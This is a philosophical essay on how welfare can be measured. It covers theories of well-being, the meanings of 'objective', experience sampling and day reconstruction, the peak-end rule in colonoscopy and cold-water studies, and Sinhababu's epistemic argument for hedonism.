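# Measuring welfare: how much can be counted, and how much of it can be checked in public

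## What a welfare measure could count, and what it means for one to be objective

Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Governments, economists and psychologists measure it to find out whether a policy, a market or a treatment leaves people better off. They ask people how they feel, watch what people choose, or count things such as schooling and years of life. These methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same person, partly because of disagreement about the evidence and partly because of disagreement about what makes a life go well.

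Welfare covers only what is good for someone. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Welfare also differs from moral goodness, since the wicked can prosper, as Heathwood (2010) points out in *Welfare*. And it excludes whatever is useful only as a means, such as money, medicine and sleep, which are Hooker's examples in *The Elements of Well-Being*. A researcher who finds that richer people are better off has found a cause of welfare, but still needs an account of what welfare consists of.

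### Three theories, and a case against each

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In the simplest version, which Heathwood sets out, the value of an episode of pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, and the value of a life is the balance of pleasure over pain. Friendship and knowledge matter to a hedonist, but only because people enjoy them.

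A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with measuring welfare by multiplying the intensity of pleasure by its duration. A soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of a rich human life, or the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life averages +2 on a scale of pleasure and the oyster's +0.01. After 16,000 years the oyster's total equals the human's, and after that it is larger. Many people would still choose the human life however long the oyster lived, while others accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by holding that some pleasures are better in quality than others, but this raises the question of why the quality (Mill mentions nobility) is not a good in its own right.

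Preference theory is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. "Satisfied" does not refer to a feeling here. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person ever learns of it. Hooker imagines an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years trying to find out how a child disappeared, and who dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case. Her pleasures are exactly what they would have been had she succeeded, so a hedonist has to hold that the failure itself cost her nothing. On preference theory it cost her a great deal. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that feeds people perfect illusions, is the more famous example of this kind.)

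The case against preference theory is that it counts preferences that seem to have no bearing on a person's own welfare. Heathwood asks the reader to imagine a stranger, past or future, whom the reader will never hear of. The reader would presumably prefer that this stranger not suffer from migraines. If the stranger doesn't, preference theory implies that the reader's own life has gone better, which is hard to believe. Counting only preferences about one's own life would avoid this implication, but it would also exclude Red Sox fans' preference that their team win the World Series, and surely the team's eventual win was a good thing in their lives.

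Objective list theory holds that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Hooker's list is pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Heathwood objects with the case of a man who finds intellectual work completely hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. If he goes through the motions of studying organic chemistry, he gains knowledge, so a list that includes knowledge implies that his life is to that extent better. Yet probably no one who loved him would urge him to do it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. This avoids the implication that studying chemistry benefits the man, but it again makes what is good for a person depend partly on her attitudes.

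Researchers also measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in being satisfied with one's life. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) distinguishes this view from hedonism, although researchers often call both "happiness". The difference matters in practice because someone can judge that her life is going very well even though it is strenuous and often painful.

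The history of measurement follows the theories fairly closely. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham proposed valuing each pleasure and pain an act produces by factors such as its intensity, duration, likelihood and after-effects, then subtracting the pains from the pleasures and adding up the balances of everyone affected. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Colander (2007) recounts in *Retrospectives* that Edgeworth thought utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it. Economists lost that confidence in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and they turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*,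 traces the renewed interest in measuring happiness to Richard Easterlin's 1974 work on self-reported happiness, and dates the strongest growth of "happiness economics" from the late 1990s.

### Mara and Tomas

Two invented people, each awake for 16 hours a day, illustrate the differences. Their feelings fall on a scale with pleasant states above zero and unpleasant ones below.

| | Mara | Tomas |
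|---|---|---|
| Hours at +2 | 12 | 8 |
| Hours at −1 | 4 | 8 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 6 | 8 |
| Pleasure (out of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| Friendship (out of 10) | 3 | 8 |
| Achievement (out of 10) | 2 | 7 |

Tomas has also turned down an easier job that he expected to enjoy more than the one he has.

A hedonist will put Mara ahead on the first two rows, since she has four more good hours and four fewer bad ones. Anyone who measures welfare by people's own verdicts on their lives will put Tomas ahead, 8 to 6. On an objective list of pleasure, friendship and achievement, Mara leads on one good and Tomas on two, so the answer depends on how much each good counts. For a preference theorist, Tomas's refusal of the job offer supports the view that he is better off where he is, because he wanted the harder job more, all things considered, even though he expected to enjoy it less. But this evidence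 concerns only two lives that were open to Tomas, so nothing about Mara follows from it.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has at least three meanings in this debate, so asking which of these measures is objective doesn't settle the matter. A lot of confusion comes from switching between those meanings.

"Objective" can describe the good itself. Raibley, in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, calls a fact about value objective if it holds independently of anyone's beliefs, desires and likings. If knowledge is good for Tomas whether or not he cares about it, its goodness is *attitude-independent*. Objective list theories treat at least some goods this way, and preference theory does not. Hedonism is harder to place. If pleasure is a felt quality that is good for a person whether she wants it or not, hedonism looks like an objective list theory with one item. If pleasure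 consists in enjoying or liking something, as in Fred Feldman's version, hedonism looks more like preference theory. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, complain that philosophers rarely make clear how they draw the distinction, though different ways of drawing it classify the theories differently.

"Objective" can also describe the measurement. A measurement is *publicly checkable* if other people can confirm or correct it using evidence they can also obtain. Anyone with access to Tomas's calendar and his friends can check how many evenings he spent with them last month. They can't check in the same way how warm he felt on those evenings, although his face, behaviour and later remarks provide some evidence.

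Finally, "objective" can mean that a result *does not depend on the evaluator's values*, so that two researchers with opposite ideas of the good life would reach it from the same data.

A measure can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an observer holds that friendship is good for people regardless of what they want, and gives Tomas an 8 for friendship on a hunch after one dinner. The good is attitude-independent, but the number is almost impossible to check. On preference theory, by contrast, what is good for Tomas depends entirely on his attitudes, yet anyone can read the written job offer and his written refusal. This is why van der Deijl warns against confusing objective *measures* of welfare with objective list *theories*. A statistician can count vaccinations and school attendance as signs of how children are doing without believing that a vaccination, or anything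 on an objective list, is good in itself.

Public checking does not remove the evaluator's values either. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes a UK Treasury economist who takes "evaluation" to mean cost-benefit analysis. The prices in such an analysis may be public, but treating willingness to pay as the measure of what is good for people is still a value judgement, and the economist had stopped noticing that he was making it. Alexandrova argues more broadly that every choice of a welfare measure involves such a judgement, which limits what a researcher can find. Psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires cannot discover that someone who constantly complains about their life is in fact doing well, and those who measure only feelings cannot discover that a tormented artist who wholeheartedly endorses her life is faring well.

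In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep value judgements out of science. He distinguished appraising something by an ideal from estimating how far it has the features that the ideal requires. A scientist who only estimates will assert only conditionals, such as "If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, Mara is better off", which an Aristotelian could accept without accepting hedonism. Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose which conditionals to investigate. Ordinary people disagree about welfare, so deferring to them settles little. Researchers also cannot investigate every theory if they include those on which welfare is knowledge of God or a meditative state. And she thinks leaving the values to philosophers would not help, because value judgements keep arising in the details of a study, such as deciding which forms of parental involvement are "healthy".

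Alexandrova is right that the value judgement does not go away. Still, stating a result conditionally is more useful than her argument may suggest, because it shows readers the judgement. Her own first rule for researchers, that they should make their value presuppositions explicit, is similar. People have to drop the "if" only when they act on the result, and at that point she wants an open process in which the people affected have a say. The choice of values would still be a value judgement, but those who make it would have to answer to others.

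### Selection, level and weight

An evaluator's own sense of what matters can enter a welfare measure when they choose what to count, judge how much of each thing a person has, and weigh those things against each other. The worry at each of these three steps is that the evaluator may rely on private intuition, a value judgement based only on how things seem to the person making it.

For selection, Hooker describes a test. Imagine two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good, say achievement. If the life with more achievement is no better for the person living it, achievement is off the list. If it is better, ask why. Perhaps the extra achievement brought extra pleasure, and the pleasure did all the work. Hooker rejects that explanation for achievement because the two need not go together: people sacrifice pleasure for their goals, and some never find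 out that they succeeded. (Mara and Tomas would be useless for the test, since they differ in everything at once.)

The second half of this procedure is ordinary argument, which other people can join. The first half is a judgment about two imagined lives, and careful people judge them differently. Hooker leaves the appreciation of beauty and a morally good life off his list, while Raibley reports that objective theorists have thought both directly good for people. People also disagree about who should decide. Van der Deijl notes that, among those who measure welfare by what people are able to do and be, Martha Nussbaum defends a specific list and Amartya Sen leaves the choice to public deliberation.

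Selection is a problem for the other theories too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, hedonism and preference theory can also be based only on reflective judgement, which one may call intuition. A preference theorist also has to decide which preferences count. In Heathwood's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is water, but it is sulphuric acid. The usual remedy is to count only what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. But a fully informed version of the man might love experimental music that the actual man hates. Heathwood also suspects that theorists who describe ideal preferences are often consulting their own views about which things are worth wanting. If so, they are implicitly relying on an objective list.

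The level is how much of a counted good a person has. Some levels are close to plain counting, such as hours or meetings. Others depend on a judgement of value. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Hooker holds that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones, and that knowing the basic truths of physics matters more than knowing some middling players' batting averages from thirty-three years ago. If Mara has finished five hundred crosswords while Tomas was building one bridge, an evaluator who gives her a 2 and him a 7 has to rank crosswords against bridges, and a reader who sees only the two numbers can't tell how. Part of the ranking can still be checked against records of how long each achievement took and how many people have tried it and failed, but those records can't establish that difficulty adds to an achievement's value.

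A good's weight is how much one unit of it adds to welfare compared with one unit of another good. Heathwood asks how the knowledge gained from a newspaper article compares with the freedom gained each day when speed limits go up, and reports that some philosophers doubt there is any fact to know here. Suppose friendship and achievement have a weight of 1 each and pleasure has a weight of *w*. Mara's total is then 8*w* + 5 and Tomas's is 5*w* + 15, so Tomas is ahead if *w* is less than 3⅓ and Mara is ahead if it is more. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the list and on every score in the table, but still disagree about who has the better life because they weight pleasure differently.

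Hedonists have an easier time here, since they convert everything into pleasure and pain before adding. But they still have to decide whether an hour at −1 cancels an hour at +1, or whether suffering counts for more than equally intense pleasure.

### What the numbers have to mean

Whether scores can be added and weighted this way depends on the kind of scale they are on. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. On an *interval* scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as on a thermometer.

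With equal weights, the three goods add up to 13 for Mara and 20 for Tomas. If the pleasure scores are only ordinal, any other numbers in the same order are just as good, including the squares of the original ones. Squaring turns Mara's 8 into 64 and Tomas's 5 into 25, and the totals become 69 and 40. Mara now ranks above Tomas, although nothing about either of them has changed. So a weight has no definite meaning unless the units it multiplies have a fixed size.

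The choice of numbers on the feeling scale matters less in this case. The two days differ only in four hours, which Mara spends at the higher level and Tomas at the lower. Mara comes out ahead whatever numbers the levels are given, provided the higher level keeps the higher number and the levels mean the same for both people. An ordinal scale cannot show how far ahead she is. In most comparisons, the choice of numbers can also change who comes out ahead. One hour at +2 and one at −1 add up to more than two hours at zero, but if the unpleasant hour should be scored −3, they add up to less.

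A hedonist who wants to add up how good a day was needs more than a ranking of experiences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to put numbers on preferences using the gambles a person would accept. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) use time instead of chance. If two hours of a mild pleasure are worth exactly as much as one hour of a stronger one, the stronger pleasure is twice as far above neutral. Anyone can check the hours, but someone still has to judge that the two stretches are worth the same, and only the person who felt them has first-hand evidence.

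## Measuring feelings from moment to moment

A hedonist can add up Mara's and Tomas's hours only after finding out how they felt in each one. Psychologists mainly measure such feelings either by interrupting people during the day to ask how they feel, or by helping them reconstruct the previous day and asking how they felt during each part of it.

### Interrupting the day, or rebuilding it

In *experience sampling*, a participant carries a pager or phone that goes off at times she can't predict. Each time, she notes what she is doing and rates how she feels right then. Because the times are random, researchers can treat her ratings as a sample of the whole day. If she feels bad at a quarter of the prompts, they estimate that she feels bad a quarter of the time.

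One day's sample is small, though. Suppose Mara's phone goes off eight times. On average two of the prompts will fall in her four unpleasant hours, but on about one day in ten none will, and her record will show an entirely pleasant day. So researchers need many prompts, and each one is a nuisance. People may also ignore the phone while they are driving or quarrelling, so the sample will include too few of those moments.

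The *day reconstruction method* is a cheaper substitute. *DRM Documentation* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) presents it as a combination of experience sampling and the time diary, in which people record how they spent a day. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, like the scenes of a film, and make notes on each in a private diary to help them recall the day. They then answer the same questions about each episode in order: when it began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and how strongly they had each of a list of feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Researchers can use the start and end times to weight each rating by the length of the episode.

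The same researchers tried the method on 909 employed women in Texas, as they report in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004). The women's average age was 38 and their average income was nearly $55,000, according to HealthDay's *Experimental Diaries Give Insight Into Well-Being*. For each activity, the researchers averaged the ratings of three positive feelings: "happy", "warm/friendly" and "enjoying myself".

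| Activity | Average positive feeling (0–6) |
|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 |
| Socializing | 4.59 |
| Watching TV | 4.19 |
| Taking care of children | 3.86 |
| Working | 3.62 |
| Commuting | 3.45 |

Company mattered as well as activity. The women particularly enjoyed relaxing with friends and lunch with co-workers, and they disliked being with their boss.

These reports are still memories, if only a day old. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues found that they closely matched established results from experience sampling, but those results came from other people. In a more direct test, 94 working women rated their feelings six times over 24 hours and then, at the end of the day, rated the same hours from memory. After correction for random error, the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.58 for stress on a working day to 0.90 for happiness on a day off. (A correlation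 of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) So the method works well for identifying who had the happier day off, but noticeably less well for identifying who had the more stressful day at work. These women also recalled their feelings sooner than people who reconstruct the day before.

Neither method directly produces a number like Mara's +2. A participant in the Texas study rated several positive feelings and six negative ones for each episode, and the researchers had to combine the ratings. One common way is to subtract the average negative rating from the average positive one. Suppose a woman rates an hour by giving each of the three positive feelings a 2, anger a 6 and the other five negative feelings a 0. Her positive average is 2 and her negative average is 1, so the hour scores +1 and counts as pleasant, even though her strongest feeling by far was anger. Kahneman,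 in *Objective happiness*, accepts that good and bad feelings can be active at the same time, but he thinks a single value from bad to good is still a useful description of a moment. He may be right, but the researcher still chooses which feelings to include and how to combine them.

### From moments to a total

Kahneman proposes valuing an episode by adding up the momentary feeling in it over its whole duration. He defines a person's *objective happiness* over a period as the average of their momentary feeling in that period. Mara's day totals 12 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 20, and Tomas's totals 8 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 8. Divided by 16 hours, the averages are 1.25 and 0.5, so Mara is better off by either measure.

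The sum and the average agree here because both people were awake for 16 hours. They can disagree when the lengths differ. If Mara were awake for four more hours, all at +0.5, her total would rise to 22 but her average would fall to 1.1. Whether the extra hours made her day better depends on which figure one uses, and more data about her feelings would not settle which to use.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) sets out conditions that, if one accepts them, leave no alternative to adding up feelings over time. The conditions concern a *profile*, a record of how good or bad a person feels at each instant over a period of time.

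1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total value of a profile unchanged.
2. Raising the level of feeling at some moments never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

Given some technical assumptions, they prove that these conditions hold if and only if there is a value function *v*, with *v*(0) = 0, such that one profile is better than another exactly when the integral of *v*(feeling) over time is larger. An integral is the area under a curve, which a sum over moments approaches as the moments get shorter. The function *v* never falls as feeling rises, but its graph need not be a straight line.

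The proof starts by cutting a day into equal stretches. The third condition implies that the ranking of what happens in one stretch doesn't depend on the rest of the day. A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then allows each stretch to have its own score and the scores to be added. By the first condition, neutral time contributes nothing, so an hour of some feeling surrounded by neutral time is worth the same wherever it falls. Every stretch therefore has the same scoring rule, and the sum becomes an integral as the stretches get shorter.

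This first theorem doesn't yet give the totals of 20 and 8. It permits adding only after a function *v* has converted the reported levels into values, and many different functions satisfy the conditions. For example, *v* could leave +2 unchanged but turn −1 into −2, to give suffering more weight. Mara's day would then be worth 16 and Tomas's 0.

To add the raw scores, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin need a further condition. If the level of feeling in each of two profiles rises by the same amount for the same length of time, the ranking of the two profiles must stay the same. An extra unit of feeling for an hour is then worth as much to someone in agony as to someone who is already cheerful, which makes *v* a straight line. This condition also lets them derive the third one instead of assuming it. It amounts to requiring an interval scale, which an ordinary 0-to-6 questionnaire doesn't guarantee.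 Skyrms and Narens's method of trading hours of one pleasure against hours of another is one way to look for such a scale.

The *U-index* avoids much of this. It is the share of a person's time spent in unpleasant episodes, meaning those in which her strongest feeling is negative. If the strongest feeling was negative in every hour at −1 and in no other hour, Mara's U-index is 4/16, or 25%, and Tomas's is 8/16, or 50%, so she is again better off. The researcher only needs to know which feeling was strongest in each episode, so it doesn't matter if one participant saves the top of the scale for ecstasy and another gives out sixes freely, as long as each treats positive and negative feelings alike. The furious woman's hour, which came out at +1 on the averages, counts as unpleasant.

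The drawback is that the U-index uses intensity only to identify the strongest feeling. If Mara's four bad hours were at −7 instead of −1, her total would be −4, well below Tomas's 8, but her U-index would still be half of his. A government that used only the U-index would have no reason to relieve people's severe pain unless it could bring them all the way to a pleasant state. The index's inventors, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), stress in *Rejoinder* that they did not attempt a comprehensive measure of well-being.

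### Why not ask people afterwards?

It would be much easier to ask Mara in the evening how good her day was. The main argument against doing so is that, in experiments on pain, people's memories differed systematically from their own earlier reports.

In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman published a study of patients at a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. There were 154 patients, according to the neuroscientist Shadmehr (2013). They reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures varied widely in length, with an average of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that the correlation between duration and remembered pain was only 0.03, while the correlation between remembered pain and the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the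 last few moments was 0.67. They call this pattern the *peak-end rule*, and the lack of any effect of length *duration neglect*.

Under the peak-end rule, the end of an experience counts heavily, so adding some milder pain at the end of a procedure should improve the memory of it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group, against 2.5 in the other. When patients later rated their total discomfort, the average was 4.4 in the group with the extra time and 4.9 in the other.

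The effect is real but fairly small, and smaller still on what patients did next. Over about five years, 53% of the group with the milder ending came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. A difference of that size could easily be chance, although it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings. The trial also complicates the simple version of the peak-end rule, because remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (0.56) than with either the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Patients' memories evidently reflected more than those two moments. Remembered discomfort was again almost unrelated to the procedure's length (0.10).

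A laboratory experiment from 1993 shows the conflict more clearly, because each participant went through both versions. As Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe it, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When told they would have to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased during the extra half-minute. Most could correctly answer a question about how long each trial had lasted, so they weren't confused about the times. They didn't enjoy the extra half-minute either, since everyone took their hand out as soon as they could.

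In this case, calling the choice a mistake doesn't require any theory of welfare that the participants would reject. When the researchers described a short and a long trial side by side to other people, almost all of them preferred the short one. They went wrong only when they judged such trials one at a time. (The longer trial is also a good illustration of why Kahneman adds feelings within an episode. Its *average* pain was lower, so averaging over the time in the water would repeat the participants' error.)

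The evidence is limited. As Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin acknowledge, the episodes were short, the participants were passive, and none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, whereas most days include both. Day reconstruction solves only part of the problem. Participants give the start and end of each episode, so researchers can account for the duration that ratings neglect, but a woman who rates yesterday's two-hour meeting may still be rating its worst moment and its last five minutes.

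### How objective is objective happiness?

Kahneman calls his measure objective because the total is calculated from the record by a fixed rule, rather than taken from the person's overall verdict. The calculation can be checked in public, since anyone who has Mara's scores and accepts the rule should get 20. But the scores come from Mara, and nobody else can observe the feeling she was rating.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that loudness is as private as pleasure, yet psychologists have measured it for decades. Reports of loudness rise with the physical intensity of a sound in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. Reports of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks show the same kind of pattern, which arbitrary answers would not produce. Observers can also judge other people's feelings fairly well. When an observer estimated colonoscopy patients'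 discomfort minute by minute, the peak-end average of those estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. I think this evidence is enough to reject the old view that private feelings can't be measured at all.

The reply works less well for ordinary moods, which make up much of a day. An experimenter can double the strength of a sugar solution and see whether the ratings follow, but has no comparable way to vary how vaguely fed up someone feels. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people can be wrong about such feelings even while they are having them. He gives the example of a refrigerator's whine, which someone may stop noticing, realising how unpleasant it was only when it stops. Low-level anxiety may work the same way. If it does, prompting people more often won't help, because they are already mistaken when they report the feeling. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin hold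 that pleasure and displeasure are easy to recognise, which is plausible for an electric shock but much less so for a background mood.

The total also depends on where zero is. The case for a natural zero rests on an analogy with temperature. Someone who puts each hand in a different pail of warm water will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The water temperature that feels neutral varies, but the neutral feeling, on this view, stays the same. Suppose that what Mara and Tomas call neutral is mildly unpleasant, so every score should be one point lower. Mara's total drops from 20 to 4 and Tomas's from 8 to −8. Mara's total is still higher because their days are equally long, but Tomas's day now counts as worse than nothing instead of worth having. Even a tiny error matters over a long enough life. If the oyster's score should have been −0.01 instead of +0.01, every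 extra century makes its life worse.

The conditions above also imply that all moments count equally, so the total depends only on how much time is spent at each level of feeling. A life that starts in misery and ends in joy therefore has the same total as one that starts in joy and ends in misery, though many people would choose the first. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that this neutrality about time and the third condition, which lets each part of a life be valued separately, both face philosophical problems serious enough that they may need rethinking.

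Part of the disagreement disappears because the theory adds up feelings, not events. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin can accept that the value of a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether one played tennis all morning, because tiredness affects how the walk feels. Hope makes the early years of an improving life more pleasant, and the scores should already include that pleasure. If someone still prefers the improving life when the two lives contain the same feelings in a different order, she values the shape of a life for its own sake. A hedonist can refuse to count that shape, but this is a value judgement that no diary could confirm.

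The reply also relies on strong assumptions about the scores. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) identifies two requirements for adding episodes together: the measurement must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and each episode must be independent of any others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both may be hard to find. A colonoscopy is a reasonable candidate, but a week spent waiting for its result is not, because the result will affect how the patient feels about everything else.

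Some critics doubt that the sum measures even happiness, let alone welfare. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and welfare economics*, rejects the identification of welfare with a sum of momentary pleasures, and argues that "happiness" is too ambiguous for economists to use in place of preference satisfaction. A cheerful woman with a toothache has a bad afternoon on Kahneman's measure, yet few of her friends would say she had become unhappy. Her friends are judging her general emotional condition, which affects how she takes the toothache, while the sum measures how the afternoon felt.

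In 2005, Alexandrova raised a different objection, that people are not always mistaken when they revise their view of a past feeling. Suppose Mara spends a dinner laughing at an absent friend and is ashamed of it the next morning. She may decide that the evening added nothing to her happiness. Unlike a patient who forgets how long a colonoscopy lasted, she remembers the laughter accurately. Kahneman's rule still counts the evening at full value.

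A hedonist will answer that the shame counts too, as an unpleasant feeling on the morning she has it, but that it can't make the earlier laughter less pleasant. This seems right about how the evening felt. But Alexandrova's point is about whether the person's considered view of her own feelings should count at all in judging how happy she was, and the hedonist assumes that it shouldn't. The experiments on pain can't settle this either, because the participants had no reason to think better or worse of their pain afterwards.

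The defenders claim less than the word "objective" suggests. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin decline to endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as the masters of human action, and they apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience a relevant standard. Kahneman later worked with a hybrid concept of well-being that includes both people's feelings and their evaluations of their lives. The value judgment is easy to accept for a few minutes of pain during a medical procedure, and adding up the moments is a better guide there than memory. Applying the same arithmetic to a whole life depends on a zero point, an interval scale and neutrality about time, which people can reasonably dispute.

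An instrument that read feelings directly from the body would at least let other people check what someone reports feeling. Facial movements and other physical signs correlate with people's reports, but imperfectly. The most promising results concern pain. In 2013 a group led by the neuroscientist Tor Wager trained a computer program on brain scans to predict how much pain people reported from heat on the skin. The program could then distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth in people it had not been trained on. Pleasure and everyday mood have proved harder to measure this way. When Kristen Lindquist and other psychologists pooled nearly 400 brain-imaging studies in 2016, they found little sign of regions that respond only to good feelings or only to bad ones. Even the pain program doesn't provide an independent check, because the researchers trained it to match people's reports. If a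 scan result differed from a patient's report, they would need some further reason to believe the scan.

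## Whether pleasure is the only good we can know without intuition

No diary or brain scan can establish that feelings are the only things worth recording. A hedonist needs a separate argument for that, and the usual one relies on intuition to compare imagined lives. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu instead argues that intuitions about value are too unreliable to count against hedonism, though he accepts that it is counterintuitive. He thinks people can still know that pleasure is good just by attending to how it feels.

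Sinhababu's argument is about moral value, meaning what makes the world better, and not welfare as such. But it matters for welfare too, because anyone who says that friendship is good for Tomas, whether or not he enjoys it, seems to rely on the kind of judgement that Sinhababu wants people to stop trusting.

### From disagreement to doubt

The argument starts as a case for complete moral scepticism, with four premises:

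1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree about morality widely and deeply.
3. Where there is widespread error about a topic, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

Widespread disagreement implies widespread error, so together these premises require us to give up all our moral beliefs. Sinhababu argues that introspection of pleasure is an exception to premise 4, and the only one he knows of.

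Sinhababu illustrates the depth of moral disagreement with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. He also cites disagreements about slavery, genocide, gender roles and the treatment of animals. He thinks people's moral beliefs often shape their factual beliefs. For example, people who already believe that men should have authority over women readily accept the claim that women are less rational. This answers the possible objection that people share basic values and disagree only about the facts, like two doctors who both want to cure a patient but disagree about a drug.

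Disagreement casts doubt on the process that produced the conflicting answers. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a moral question and 40% answer no. Whichever answer is correct, a process that produced all of these answers was right at most 60% of the time. If many important questions divide people like this, the process is unreliable, and it probably produced your own answers too. Sinhababu points out that you can similarly infer that you have an appendix, though you have presumably never seen it, from what surgeons found in other people.

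A process that produces only a few moral beliefs could still be reliable, so he considers some candidates. Philosophers often use *reflective equilibrium*, in which they adjust general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. But fitting a principle to judgements we should have given up does nothing to support it. Analysing concepts is more reliable, and may show how goodness relates to right action, but it can't show that anything is good.

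But the disagreement he describes is mostly about how to treat other people, and much less about what makes a life go well. Telemachus refuses to give the women a clean death. Denying them one is a harsher punishment only if a painful death is worse for them, so he and a horrified modern reader apparently agree about what was bad for the women but disagree about what they deserved.

Sinhababu has an answer to cases where cultures agree. If all cultures hold that people should provide for their elderly parents, this may be because parents everywhere help teach their children morality. Agreement about friendship could have a similar explanation. But the failures of moral judgement discredit judgements about welfare only if both come from the same process. Sinhababu thinks that ordinary moral beliefs come from emotions such as approval, disgust and hope. If so, beliefs about what is good for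 people probably do too, but the history of moral disagreement doesn't establish this psychological theory.

### Does pleasure show us that it is good?

The exception to premise 4 relies on *phenomenal introspection*, attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, Sinhababu says, someone enjoying a meal can notice that her pleasure is good. He reports that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, but that eating or drinking something pleasant convinces him again. If another person had exactly the same experience, it would have the same features, so that person's pleasure would also be good.

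In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People had reason to trust the telescope when it showed moons around Jupiter, because it had worked for distant objects on Earth. Similarly, he thinks we should trust introspection about goodness because it works for features of experience such as brightness and loudness.

"Pleasure feels good" is ambiguous, because it can describe what an experience is like or mean that the experience is worth having. A nihilist, who believes that nothing is good or bad, could eat the same cake as Sinhababu, agree that it is delicious and describe the pleasure exactly as he does, but deny that the pleasure is worth having. Her description of the experience seems complete, whereas someone who denied that their experience of yellow was bright would have misdescribed it. If the nihilist's description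 is complete, goodness isn't a felt feature in the way that brightness is.

Sinhababu can reply that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, as water and H2O are. The nihilist would then have noticed goodness without recognising it, just as people drank water for millennia without knowing that it was H2O. This reply is coherent, but introspecting pleasure doesn't show that it is identical to goodness, any more than drinking water shows that it is H2O, so he needs some other reason to believe they are identical.

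He finds one in a theory of moral feelings, which holds that good things are those that hope and delight accurately represent. On this theory, a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, so sadness felt in sympathy with a friend is accurate if the friend is sad. Hope and delight are pleasant, so what they accurately represent is pleasure. The weak point is the claim about resemblance, since many things represent accurately without resembling their objects, as when a shrill alarm correctly signals a silent gas leak.

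In the 2023 essay, Sinhababu defends the view that hope represents what it resembles on the ground that moral truth has to be the same for all possible beings. He rejects the view that hope represents whatever usually causes it, because different things cause hope in different creatures. If hope represents what it resembles, it represents the same thing in everyone. But the nihilist doesn't accept that there are any universal moral truths for hope to represent. Sinhababu also uses this theory to answer the objection that introspection can't detect moral value, and he uses the unreliability of other moral beliefs to answer the objection that the theory leaves out other goods. The two arguments support each other, but a reader who doubts both has no reason to accept either.

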